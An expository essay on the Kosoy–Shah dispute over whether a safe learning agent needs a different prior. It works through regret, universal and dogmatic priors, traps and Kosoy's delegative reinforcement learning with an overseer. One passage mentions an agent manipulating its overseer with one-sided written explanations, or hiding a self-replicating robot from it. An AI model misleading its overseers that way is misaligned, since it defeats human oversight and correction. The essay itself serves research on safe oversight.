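# Whether a safe agent needs a different prior over hypotheses than a merely capable one

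## The question and the terms it needs

In learning theory, a prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to rival descriptions of its world before it has any data. The agent may be a robot, a trading program or a language model that controls a computer. It does not know beforehand how its world works, and it chooses actions, observes the results and collects reward. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such agents. Many of its theorems bound how much reward an agent loses while it learns how its world works, and these bounds depend on the prior.

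All of that concerns capability. An agent that must also be safe has to avoid doing lasting harm while it learns, and it is not obvious whether this calls for a different prior or only for more care in using the same one. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about this in a short exchange of comments in 2019. Their disagreement is rather hard to state exactly without some vocabulary.

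### An agent with a pump

For example, a program might run a pump. In each round it chooses the high or the low setting, and it earns a reward of 1 if the tank fills and 0 if it does not. The program knows from the start that the low setting fills the tank half the time, but it does not know how often the high setting does.

A *hypothesis* is a complete candidate description of how the environment responds to each action. Here, the high setting fills the tank 90% of the time under hypothesis A and only 30% under hypothesis B. These two hypotheses form the *hypothesis class*, the set of hypotheses with non-zero prior weight. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. "Always low" and "try high ten times, then keep the setting with the better record" are both policies.

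The prior weight w(h) of a hypothesis h is its probability before any data. Suppose the builders doubt the high setting and choose w(A) = 0.2 and w(B) = 0.8. The program tries the high setting once, and the tank fills. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior* by multiplying each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what happened, then rescaling the products to sum to one.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Chance of a fill | Product | Posterior |
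|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

A second fill in a row raises the probability of A to 0.69, and a third raises it to 0.87. The builders' doubt only delayed the program slightly. A mistaken prior usually does little harm when every error is minor and each round is like the last.

*Regret* measures how much reward the hesitation loses. It is the reward that a reference policy, usually the best one for the environment, would have earned minus what the agent earned. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the paper behind the exchange with Shah, defines it this way in terms of expected utility. If A is true, the best policy is to always choose high, which earns 90 on average over 100 rounds. A program that always chose low would earn 50, a regret of 40. If B is true, the same program has no regret. An agent is usually said to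 learn if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Under A, "always low" fails this test because its regret grows by 0.4 every round.

*Bayesian regret* is the agent's expected regret when the true environment is drawn at random from the prior, as defined in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For the stubborn program it is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 0 = 8. If the builders had given A a weight of only 0.01, it would be 0.4, though the program's regret would still be 40 wherever A is true. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) makes the general point that an algorithm with a guarantee in expectation over the prior can still learn poorly in some hard environments.

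Regret against the best policy is never negative, so regret under h cannot exceed the Bayesian regret divided by w(h), which in the example is 8 / 0.2 = 40. Kosoy takes the same step with N equally weighted hypotheses, where the bound for the worst one is N times the bound on the average. If a hypothesis has a weight of one in a million, the bound on regret under it is a million times the Bayesian regret.

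These bounds also rest on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. If the high setting fills the tank 60% of the time, neither A nor B is true and the theorems do not apply. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) adopts realizability as a standard assumption, as does most work of this kind. When it holds, the exact prior weights can matter little. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) cites a result that Bayesian regret still grows more slowly than time under a wrong prior, provided that the wrong prior rules out nothing that the right one allows. But that result is for episodic learning, in which the agent gets a fresh start after each trial, so it does not cover settings where a single mistake can be permanent.

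### The universal prior

An agent meant to cope with almost any world needs an enormous class of hypotheses and a rule for weighting them. The standard theoretical rule uses *description length*, K(h), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces h on some fixed universal computer. A sequence that alternates 0 and 1 forever has a very short program, while the shortest program for the results of a million fair coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than a million bits.

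A simplicity prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and the *universal prior*, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, is the simplicity prior over all computable hypotheses. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write the weight of a hypothesis h as 2^(−K(h)) / Z, where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program for h and the constant Z makes the weights sum to one. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1024 of the weight. If h is true, the total squared error of a predictor with this prior is at most of the order of K(h), however long the sequence it predicts.

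The corresponding agent is AIXI, an idealised design by Marcus Hutter that plans with a posterior obtained by updating the universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no agent earns more expected reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but that AIXI need not do best in any particular one. AIXI is also uncomputable, so it lies outside its own hypothesis class.

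The universal prior also depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer alters description lengths by at most a constant, the size of a program that translates between the two, and theorists often ignore it. But the constant appears in an exponent, and its effect can be serious. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites results in which a badly chosen universal prior keeps AIXI from ever converging to optimal action. So even someone who cares only about capability needs to specify which universal prior to use.

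### What Kosoy and Shah disagreed about

In Kosoy's 2019 paper, a learning agent can hand its turn to an *overseer* and learn from what the overseer does. The overseer, which the paper calls an "advisor", is a trusted person or policy. According to *New paper* (2019), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the wider aim was to understand human-in-the-loop learning systems with formal guarantees, including guarantees of safety. Shah summarised the paper in the *Alignment Newsletter*, and Kosoy replied in the comments.

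Later in the conversation, Shah worried that an algorithm of this sort needs the right set of hypotheses, and that getting this set seems to be the main difficulty. On that view, a theorem that assumes a finite list of hypotheses, including the true one, does not address that difficulty.

Kosoy answered that the hypotheses should ultimately come from something like the universal prior, or from whatever has to replace it to make general intelligence computationally efficient. Kosoy argued that anyone who wants a very capable agent must find such a prior anyway, and that safety doesn't make the choice substantially different or harder. Such an agent already has to model people, Kosoy argued, so having to model the overseer adds little difficulty.

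Shah thought this was wrong but had trouble saying why. Shah's intuition was that the prior used in practice would contain many more hypotheses for capable behaviour than for behaviour that is both safe and capable. Shah also did not expect anyone to write down an explicit prior, and doubted that a real system's implicit prior would look anything like the universal prior.

### Two meanings of "prior"

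Part of the disagreement is about what "prior" means. Kosoy replied that it makes no difference whether a prior is explicit, because by "prior" Kosoy meant, more or less, whichever probability measure gives an algorithm its best Bayesian regret bound. This reverses the usual order, since one starts with the algorithm and then asks which weighting of environments makes its average performance look good. A pump program that abandons the high setting after a single failure does well if B is true and badly if A is. In Kosoy's sense, its prior gives B much more weight than A, whether or not the number 0.8 appears in its code.

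Taken literally, the definition would favor a prior that puts all its probability on the one environment the algorithm handles best, so it must also require the prior to be broad. Kosoy later spoke of a "natural" prior, and claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret relative to one. The claim is supposed to cover deep neural networks, although nobody yet knows how to describe their prior.

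Kosoy's overview of this research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), lists what a practical substitute for the universal prior would need. It should favour hypotheses that are simple to describe, but be rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world. A good policy for each hypothesis should be feasible to compute, and there should be a feasible learning algorithm with a good regret bound. The overview suggests that transformers, the networks behind current language models, may already learn with a prior of this kind. The list does not include safety, and it mentions irreversible mistakes only as something to assume away to get the regret bound.

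Shah was thinking of a prior as a trained system's tendency to favour some behaviours over others, usually called inductive bias. Many different behaviours fit the finite set of training examples, and the architecture, data and optimiser together determine which one the network learns. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the case that makes this a safety concern, in which a model may do well on its training loss yet act unsafely in a different setting, for instance after its inputs shift or human oversight lapses. A prior in this sense is a weighting of behaviours and doesn't involve a regret bound.

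The two senses can coincide when the mix of training tasks becomes the model's prior. Suppose each training sequence comes from a task drawn at random with probabilities w, and a sufficiently expressive model reaches the lowest possible log loss, the standard penalty for giving low probability to what actually comes next. Li and Teng restate a known result that such a model predicts exactly as a Bayesian with prior w would after updating on the context.

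Real training stops short of the minimum loss, and Li and Teng bound the extra prediction error that results. Let η be the excess log loss in bits. Averaged over environments with weights w, the extra error is of order η. In a single environment h it can be of order η / w(h), and they prove that no better general bound exists. If η = 0.01 and an environment has weight 2^(−20), roughly one in a million, the exact Bayesian predictor has a total error of at most order 20 there, while the slightly imperfect predictor's error can reach order 10,000. This can happen if the predictor guesses at random after an opening to which the mixture assigns very low probability, which barely changes the average.

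This result concerns prediction rather than reward, and it shows what can happen in the worst case, not what is likely to happen. Still, it makes Shah's doubt more definite than it was in the comments. Two trained systems can be nearly indistinguishable by any test that averages over the prior, yet behave quite differently in a rare situation. If that situation is the dangerous one, identifying a prior by its Bayesian regret bound leaves out what Shah was asking about.

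### Other hypotheses, other weights or another rule

The question of whether a safe agent needs a different prior combines several questions. The pump example can be extended so that the high setting might burst the water main and permanently ruin the building.

The safe agent may need *other hypotheses*. A merely capable program might consider only A and B, while a safe one must also consider C, in which the main bursts. Or the safe agent may need *other weights* on the same hypotheses. Any decent model of plumbing might already include C, but the capable program might give it a weight of one in ten thousand where safety requires one in a hundred. Finally, the two programs might share the same hypotheses and weights and differ only in their *rule for acting*, with the safe one calling the overseer before using the high setting for as long as C remains plausible. In this last case, safety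 does not require a different prior.

The gap between the two programs also depends on what the reward covers. If a burst main ends all future reward, a program that maximizes only reward already has an incentive to avoid it, so a special safety prior adds less.

Kosoy's algorithm mostly changes the decision rule. It starts with equal weights on N hypotheses, discards any whose probability drops below a threshold, and delegates whenever the remaining ones don't establish that its intended action is safe. But it also changes the hypotheses somewhat, since each one pairs a description of how the environment responds with a policy for the overseer. A merely capable agent would not need the overseer's policy in this form, so the claim that safety requires no *substantially* different prior is best read as a claim that including this policy changes the prior only slightly.

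The pair also mixes two kinds of subject matter that need separate answers. A, B and C are hypotheses about the world. A safe agent and a merely capable one face the same world, so a description that is accurate for one is accurate for the other. This creates a presumption in Kosoy's favour that whatever makes the safe agent safer should lie mainly in how it acts on its beliefs.

Other hypotheses are about behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that is limited in how far it can depart from a Bayesian model of a trusted policy. The hypotheses in that model are guesses about what somebody would do. Shah's candidates are also behaviours, and training installs one of them in the system. With hypotheses of this kind, the right one for safety can differ from the right one for capability, because a harmful behaviour may earn full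 reward in training.

More data may not override the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of two hypotheses' weights by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the data. If a safe and a harmful behaviour agree in every training situation and differ only afterwards, a prior ratio of three to one in favour of the harmful one is unchanged after a million examples. Rival hypotheses about the world can also agree on all past data, but an agent that still considers both can look for an action that is tolerable under either, or ask for help. A network that has already settled into one of two behaviours no longer has those options.

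## Why no prior keeps a lone agent safe

An agent can make its worst mistake on its first move, before it has any data to learn from. A *trap* is a state in which the agent can never recover the long-run reward it has lost, like the ruined building in the pump example. Kosoy uses a small example to show that an agent with nobody to ask cannot be sure of avoiding traps.

### Two worlds with the actions swapped

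The agent in the example has two actions, a and b. It knows that it is in one of two worlds, but not which. In the a-world, action a gives a reward of 1 every time, and action b leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does. In the b-world, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

Every algorithm has to choose its first action without evidence. Let q be the probability that it starts with a, and let T be the number of rounds. In the a-world, it starts with b with probability 1 − q, which loses it all T units of reward, so its regret is at least (1 − q)T. In the b-world, its regret is at least qT. These bounds add up to T, so in at least one world the regret is T/2 or more. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which learning is supposed to prevent. The best worst-case policy is to toss a coin, which ruins the agent half the time.

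Suppose the agent is Bayesian and gives the a-world probability p. Its expected loss is p(1 − q)T + (1 − p)qT. If p is above one half, the agent minimises this by always starting with a, and the expected loss is (1 − p)T. In general, the minimum expected loss is T times the smaller of p and 1 − p. With p = 0.9 and 1,000 rounds, the expected loss is 100, because the agent loses nothing with probability 0.9 and 1,000 with probability 0.1. After one round the agent is certain which world it is in, but in the b-world it is already in the trap.

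A different prior only moves the loss from one world to the other. If the builders raise p to 0.999, the expected loss drops to 1, but the loss in the b-world is still 1,000. The lower expected loss is reassuring only if the builders had information about which world the agent would face.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An action the agent has never tried might lead to very high reward forever or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. The paper also describes a variant with a third action, which gives 0 reward and leaves the agent where it started. An agent that knows this action is harmless can stay safe by repeating it forever, but it never learns which other action leads to the high reward, and its regret grows every round. So a lone agent can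 sometimes be safe by doing nothing useful, provided someone has told it which action is harmless.

### How ordinary regret bounds avoid the problem

Many reinforcement learning algorithms come with a proof that regret grows more slowly than time. These proofs are correct, but they either rely on assumptions that exclude Kosoy's example or use a different measure of the loss in it.

The most common assumption is that there are no traps. Much of the theory concerns Markov decision processes, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can then recover from any mistake, and loses at most the reward it misses on the way back. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that this differs from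 most simplifying assumptions. An algorithm designed for normally distributed noise usually does only slightly worse when the noise has another distribution, but one designed for environments where every mistake is reversible may fail completely when a mistake isn't.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) makes a similar assumption, called recoverability, for a much wider range of environments. Under this assumption and a condition on how the agent discounts future reward, an agent that repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for it has regret that grows more slowly than time. Without recoverability, an agent that discounts the future can have regret that grows in proportion to time even if it knows its environment perfectly. Suppose each round counts half as much as the one before. An action that gives a reward of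 1 now and rules out any later reward is worth 1 to this agent, while an action that gives 0.4 every round is worth only 0.8. The agent therefore chooses the first action, knowing that it will lose all later reward. No prior could prevent this, since the agent already gives the truth probability one.

Another solution is episodic learning, in which the agent starts fresh after each episode. If an episode has 10 rounds, an agent that chooses wrongly in Kosoy's example loses 10 units in the first episode and nothing after that, or 10 out of 10,000 units over 1,000 episodes. This approach is reasonable for a game or a good simulator. Kosoy's counterexamples are spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, where a simulation may leave out important details and training in the real world risks fatal errors.

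A theorist can also keep the traps and redefine regret, comparing the agent at each round with the best it could do *from the state it has already reached*. An agent that steps into the trap incurs a regret of 1 for that round. It incurs no further regret, because every later action gives a reward of 0 and it can do no better. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent in Hell counts as a success by this measure. They instead run the agent and a reference policy separately from the same start and compare their total rewards, so the agent's regret includes all the reward it could have received by staying out of the trap.

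Kosoy adds that algorithms with good bounds of this forgiving kind, if they cover a broad enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. Random exploration is the simplest example. Suppose a program has learned that action a is the good one but still chooses between a and b at random in 1% of rounds. It then takes b once every 200 rounds on average, and the probability that it avoids b for 1,000 rounds is below 1%.

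An agent can be unsafe even if its error rate is falling. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, observes that standard online learning bounds, when applied to catastrophe, only guarantee that the *average* chance of catastrophe per round goes to zero. Safety requires the *total* chance to be small. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The average over 999 rounds is only about 0.65%, but the agent has a one in a thousand chance of surviving them all.

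### Knowing more at the start, or asking

An agent in a world with traps and no resets needs information that it can't safely gather for itself. Some researchers supply this information in advance. Plaut and colleagues describe work in which the agent already knows exactly which actions break a safety constraint, and other work in which it knows one policy that is entirely safe. Knowing one safe policy still doesn't give the agent a safe way to explore beyond it. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the results it surveys that assume a known safe policy also require that the policy be safe by some margin, that the environment reset periodically, and that the agent can observe the safety cost of its actions.

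Kosoy does not consider prior knowledge a strong assumption in itself, because if people can perform a task, somebody already knows enough to avoid its traps. But that knowledge is hard to put into the algorithm. Much of it is complicated and partly intuitive, and writing it out as mathematics may be hopeless. This is why the agent is allowed to call on an overseer while it learns. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, likewise hold that in fully general environments an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own and needs some outside guidance.

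The universal prior is broad enough that it surely includes the true environment, or something very close to it. But including the truth doesn't determine how the agent acts, so a broad prior is not enough to keep it safe.

### A prior that enforces any policy

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a *dogmatic prior*, which keeps a Bayesian agent on any chosen computable policy by making it expect a bad outcome if it deviates. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the *value* of a policy is its expected discounted reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 in every round gives a value of 1.

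1. Choose a policy π, a small number ε, and an ordinary universal prior. Let ξ be the environment obtained by averaging the predictions of all computable environments with the weights of that prior.
2. Define a new environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays 0 from then on.
3. Mix the two, with weight 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ. After rescaling, ν has probability 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has ε/(1 + ε).
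4. Let the agent follow π. Both environments then give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities where they were, however long the agent runs.
5. Compare the agent's options. Obeying π is worth the same under ν as under ξ. Deviating is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so at most ε/(1 + ε) in all, which is less than ε.

As long as π is worth more than ε under ξ, the agent's only optimal action is the one π prescribes. With ε = 0.01, the agent follows any policy that it expects to yield more than 1% of the maximum.

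In the pump example, the policy could be "always low". The agent believes that touching the high setting even once would almost certainly end all reward, so it never touches it. If the high setting is in fact harmless and better, the agent never learns that the trap exists only in its hypotheses. Leike and Hutter give the case of an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and is dogmatically attached to a policy that gets only every third bit right, so it does worse than an agent that guesses at random.

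The mixture still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a universal prior in the full technical sense, and realizability holds whenever it held before. The construction doesn't depend on such a large class. Leike and Hutter state that Bayesian mixtures over environments that react to the agent are generally vulnerable if one may reweight the prior freely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes that don't contain their own average. The adapted proof adds a copy of each environment that matches the original while the agent follows π and gives zero reward after any deviation, and it assigns the copy much more weight than the original. These copies are *ruinous variants*, meaning that they agree with a hypothesis until a specified event happens and then give the lowest reward forever. Some designs for cautious agents add hypotheses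 like these on purpose.

Such a prior is hard to rule out, though one could object that nobody would choose it. Leike and Hutter agree that the universal computer behind it is unnatural, but they found no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Description length is also only a weak reason to exclude it. Simulating the ordinary computer on the dogmatic one takes at most about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Simulating the dogmatic computer on the ordinary one takes roughly the length of a program for the ordinary computer plus descriptions of π and ε, so a simple dogma adds fairly few bits. One could require short translations to and from a reference computer, but someone would still have to choose that computer.

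The threat also does not affect some agents. If an agent cares only about the next reward, a threat of zero reward later on does not deter it. A Bayes-optimal agent approaches the best possible performance if its hypotheses are all Markov decision processes without traps and it plans further and further ahead as time passes. A prior can affect a far-sighted agent this much only because the agent considers traps possible.

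The bad examples are also bad for capability, which helps Kosoy's side of the dispute. A designer who wants a pump program that fills tanks would reject the "always low" dogma even if they gave no thought to safety. But the construction works just as well for a policy that earns a high reward and does some harm that the reward does not measure, and then the designer would see no poor performance to warn them.

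### Exploring enough to overrule any prior

If an agent with a dogmatic prior never tests its pessimistic beliefs, the natural remedy is to make it explore more. Some agents explore enough to overcome any such prior and are guaranteed to be *asymptotically optimal*. Strong asymptotic optimality means that in every computable environment, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy approaches the best value attainable from its current situation. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only on average over time.

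This is a weaker requirement than slowly growing regret, because an agent in a trap already satisfies it. Cohen and colleagues proved that it is still too strong for an agent in a dangerous world. Their theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever.

The proof first shows that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable course of action, for any finite number of steps, infinitely often from every recurring situation that a program can recognise. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions only five times in a situation that keeps recurring. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the sixth attempt, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent must become optimal in it too. But the agent never makes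 the sixth attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second one, it misses the chance to get that reward each time the situation recurs, so it isn't optimal there. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts.

Suppose that in some recurring situation, a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent. After 300 attempts, the agent's chance of survival is below 5%, and with unlimited attempts it goes to zero. The agent can avoid this only if such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that condition "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world that has no means of destroying itself has also lost the ability to do many other things. They prove nearly the same result for weakly optimal agents, except that the opportunities may still arise, but too rarely to make up a fixed share of the time.

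AIXI avoids this fate because it isn't asymptotically optimal, and its prior can lead it to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that time never coming. At the start, trying the second action once and then acting on the result has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for the first action, so the second is worth trying. But if the agent tries it at time 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to the time never coming rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up for good, even if the second action would have started giving a reward of 1 at time 101. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, and one of them recalls wondering as a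 child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up, and never testing it.

The theorem gives no timescale for the disaster, and it applies only to agents that rule out no computable environment. An agent whose designer could exclude the worlds where the sixth attempt brings an enormous reward would not have to make that attempt, but excluding them takes prior knowledge. Together, the theorem and the dogmatic prior leave a lone agent in a general environment with two bad options. If it explores enough to correct every possible prior, it eventually does whatever would destroy it, unless it loses the opportunity first. If it explores less, it may never correct some of its initial prejudices, so it needs to start with good ones.

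### When data can correct a poor prior

Without traps, the effect of a poor prior wears off, as the builders' doubt did in the pump example. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) studied the regret that builds up in the meantime for an agent that draws a hypothesis from its posterior each round and acts on it. In a problem with two actions and two hypotheses, if the true hypothesis starts with a small weight w, regret after T rounds is at most of the order of √(T/w), and in some problems it is that large. The table compares this regret at w = 0.01, leaving out constant factors, with the loss of a Bayesian agent in Kosoy's example that gives the true world the same weight.

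| Rounds | Order of worst-case regret without traps | Regret in Kosoy's example |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the middle column, the loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as the data accumulate. In the last column it stays at 1, because the agent could make the one observation that would have corrected its prior only by entering the trap.

The dispute between Kosoy and Shah then depends largely on how one establishes that an agent is capable. Kosoy's claim looks strong if the agent has to earn its reward in a single run where ruin ends all reward, because capability then already requires avoiding traps. But most guarantees of capability assume resets or no traps, and the weights that matter here barely affect them. With episodes of 10 rounds, an agent that gives the true world a weight of 0.01 ends up only 10 units behind one that gives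 it 0.99, out of a possible 10,000. That test would give a designer little reason to prefer either prior, although in a single run without resets one earns all the reward and the other earns none.

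## How delegation to an overseer yields a regret bound

In Kosoy's example of two worlds with the actions swapped, the agent needs to ask for help only once. An overseer who knows which action is harmless takes it while the agent watches. The agent then knows which world it is in, so its regret is zero however long it runs. *Delegative reinforcement learning*, the method in Kosoy's 2019 paper, extends this to longer lists of possible worlds and to overseers who are safe but not especially good at the task.

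In each round the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the overseer picks one of the ordinary actions, which has the same effect as if the agent had picked it, and the agent sees both the choice and the state that follows. The environment never resets. It has finitely many states, and the agent knows each state's reward but not how actions lead from one state to another. A reward n rounds ahead is multiplied by γ^n, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. Kosoy multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − γ, so utility and regret both lie between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10,000 rounds if γ = 0.9999.

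### A sane overseer

To distinguish lasting damage from waste, Kosoy compares actions by the best value still attainable after them as γ approaches 1. In that limit, a wasted round has no effect on this value because it is a vanishing share of all rounds, but the loss from a burst water main does not shrink. An action enters a trap if it lowers this limiting value.

An overseer is *ε-sane* in an environment if, in every state, it never takes an action that enters a trap, and it has a probability greater than ε of taking one particular action that is optimal for all sufficiently long horizons. A pump operator who uses the better setting 60% of the time, and otherwise a worse but harmless one, is ε-sane for ε = 0.5.

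Kosoy reached this condition by weakening the one in the previous protocol, which required the overseer to choose the best action more often than any other. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy describes the method as making as many simplifying assumptions as a solution needs, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and then relaxing them.

Kosoy's earlier essay *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* concedes that requiring the overseer never to enter a trap is unrealistic for humans. It also concedes that the requirement makes the theory unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes, because the overseer must already be able to avoid all of them. A later variant of the theory allows the overseer to lose some long-term value in states where a catastrophe is impending.

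Shah worried that the overseer might not understand what the agent was doing. For example, the agent might build a complicated gadget that the overseer fails to recognise as a self-replicating robot. Kosoy replied that a sensible overseer would not do complicated things without understanding them, so the agent could not do so either. The overseer would keep a diary of the reasons for its actions, and before acting on a complicated plan, the agent would have to write the kind of explanation there that the overseer could have written. Kosoy did not think this was enough to prevent manipulation, because the agent could write down every argument for a plan and none against it.

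### What the prior contains

Each of the N hypotheses consists of a transition rule and a policy for the overseer. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state after each action, and the policy gives the probability that the overseer takes each action in each state. The uniform prior assigns each hypothesis a probability of 1/N.

The theorem requires the overseer in every pair to be ε-sane for that pair's environment. The agent gets its knowledge about safety from this requirement rather than from an initial list of safe actions. Its prior leaves out every world in which the overseer would do something ruinous, so if the agent becomes confident that the overseer might take an action, it can infer that the action is safe.

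A merely capable agent doesn't need this restriction. The universal prior over such pairs doesn't satisfy it, because the overseer enters a trap in many computable worlds, so someone would have to remove those pairs. If the real overseer is sane, removing them loses nothing, and Kosoy treats the restriction as an assumption about the overseer. But it is also a difference between the two priors, though perhaps a small one.

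### The algorithm

The algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random and acts as if it were true.

1. Draw a hypothesis according to the current probabilities, and adopt an optimal policy for it for the next T steps.
2. At each step, check the action this policy recommends. If any surviving hypothesis gives the overseer zero probability of taking that action in the current state, delegate. Otherwise take the action.
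3. Update all the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the overseer's choice.
4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability is now below a threshold η, and rescale the rest.
5. If the hypothesis from step 1 is among those discarded, spend the remainder of the T steps on actions that the overseer might take under every surviving hypothesis, and delegate when there are none.

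In the earlier pump example, the low setting fills the tank half the time. Suppose the prior gives probability 1/3 to each of three hypotheses about the high setting: it fills the tank 90% of the time (A), it fills the tank 30% of the time (B), or it bursts the main (C). The overseer uses the high setting with probability 0.6 under A, 0.2 under B and 0 under C. Let η be 0.05.

When the program draws A, it wants the high setting. Under C the overseer would never use it, so the program delegates. If the overseer then uses the high setting, C is impossible, and the program can try the high setting itself from then on. If the overseer keeps choosing low, the probabilities change like this:

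| Low choices seen | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

After the third low choice, the program discards A. The low setting is best under both B and C, so the program uses it from then on and never asks the overseer again. The program has not determined whether the high setting bursts the main, but the answer would no longer change its choice.

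The safety check in step 2 depends only on what the overseer might do, so the agent cannot take a harmless action that the overseer would never take. But the agent need not have seen the overseer act in exactly the same state before, because each hypothesis covers all states and evidence from one state bears on the others.

### Why the agent discards unlikely hypotheses

Kosoy has the agent discard very improbable hypotheses so that it can take calculated risks. Otherwise, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could still force the agent to delegate. The proof also requires discarding these hypotheses.

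The proof limits the number of delegations by showing that each one is expected to use up some of the agent's initial uncertainty. The entropy of the prior is ln N, and what the agent learns reduces it. The agent delegates only when the surviving hypotheses leave it unsure whether the overseer might take the action it wants. Since each surviving hypothesis has a probability of at least η, watching the overseer then yields, on average, information of order ηε or more. The agent can therefore delegate only about ln N / (ηε) times. Without the threshold η, the agent might delegate over a doubt so small that it would learn almost nothing from the overseer's choice, and its initial entropy would not limit the number of delegations. The bound is loose. For the pump, with ε = 0.4, the exact expression in the proof allows about 129 delegations, while the program never needs more than three.

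However, the agent may discard the true hypothesis. If A is true, the overseer still has a 0.4³, or 6.4%, chance of choosing low three times in a row. The program then fills the tank half the time when it could have filled it 90% of the time. In other cases the loss could be total, because the discarded hypothesis may be the only one that ruled out a ruinous action. Kosoy shows that the agent can discard hypotheses on at most N − 1 occasions, each with a chance of at most η of losing the true one. Averaged over the prior, the total risk is at most η(N − 1), which is 10% for the pump.

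The threshold also makes prior weights matter for safety. Suppose the builders gave C a prior weight of one in ten thousand, as the designer of a merely capable program might. The algorithm would discard C at its first update, and if C were true, the program would burst the main the first time it tried the high setting without asking. Kosoy's theorem avoids this by giving all hypotheses equal weight and keeping η below 1/N. With unequal weights, the algorithm protects the agent only from dangers whose hypotheses start above the threshold or rise above it on early evidence. This supports Shah, because a safe agent and a capable one could share every hypothesis here and still need different weights.

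### The theorem

Theorem 1 bounds the regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, by a constant times the sum of four terms:

ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²) × (1/ε + |A|)

Here |A| is the number of actions, and t̄ measures how harmful a recoverable mistake can be. Formally, t̄ is the fastest rate at which the best attainable value changes with γ, averaged over the hypotheses.

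The term ηN is the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, which the proof counts as a total loss. The term t̄/T comes from changing policy. Each block of T steps may leave the agent in a poor but recoverable state, which causes a loss of order (1 − γ)t̄. About 1/((1 − γ)T) blocks fall within the horizon, so these losses add up to order t̄/T.

The square root comes from the reward the agent loses by following wrong hypotheses. If the agent does worse than it would with the right policy, its rewards also provide evidence about which hypothesis is true, so blocks in which it loses reward count toward the same limit of ln N.

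The last term is the regret from delegating. A sane overseer can waste a lot of reward, so the proof treats all reward in any block that contains a delegation as lost, which adds (1 − γ)T to the regret for each such block. There are about ln N / (ηε) delegations. The bound has another factor of 1/η because the proof compares the agent with one that always draws the true hypothesis, while the real agent draws it with probability at least η.

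A separate inequality limits how often the agent delegates. The average probability that it delegates more than K times is at most a constant times ηN + (ln N / (Kη)) × (1/ε + |A|).

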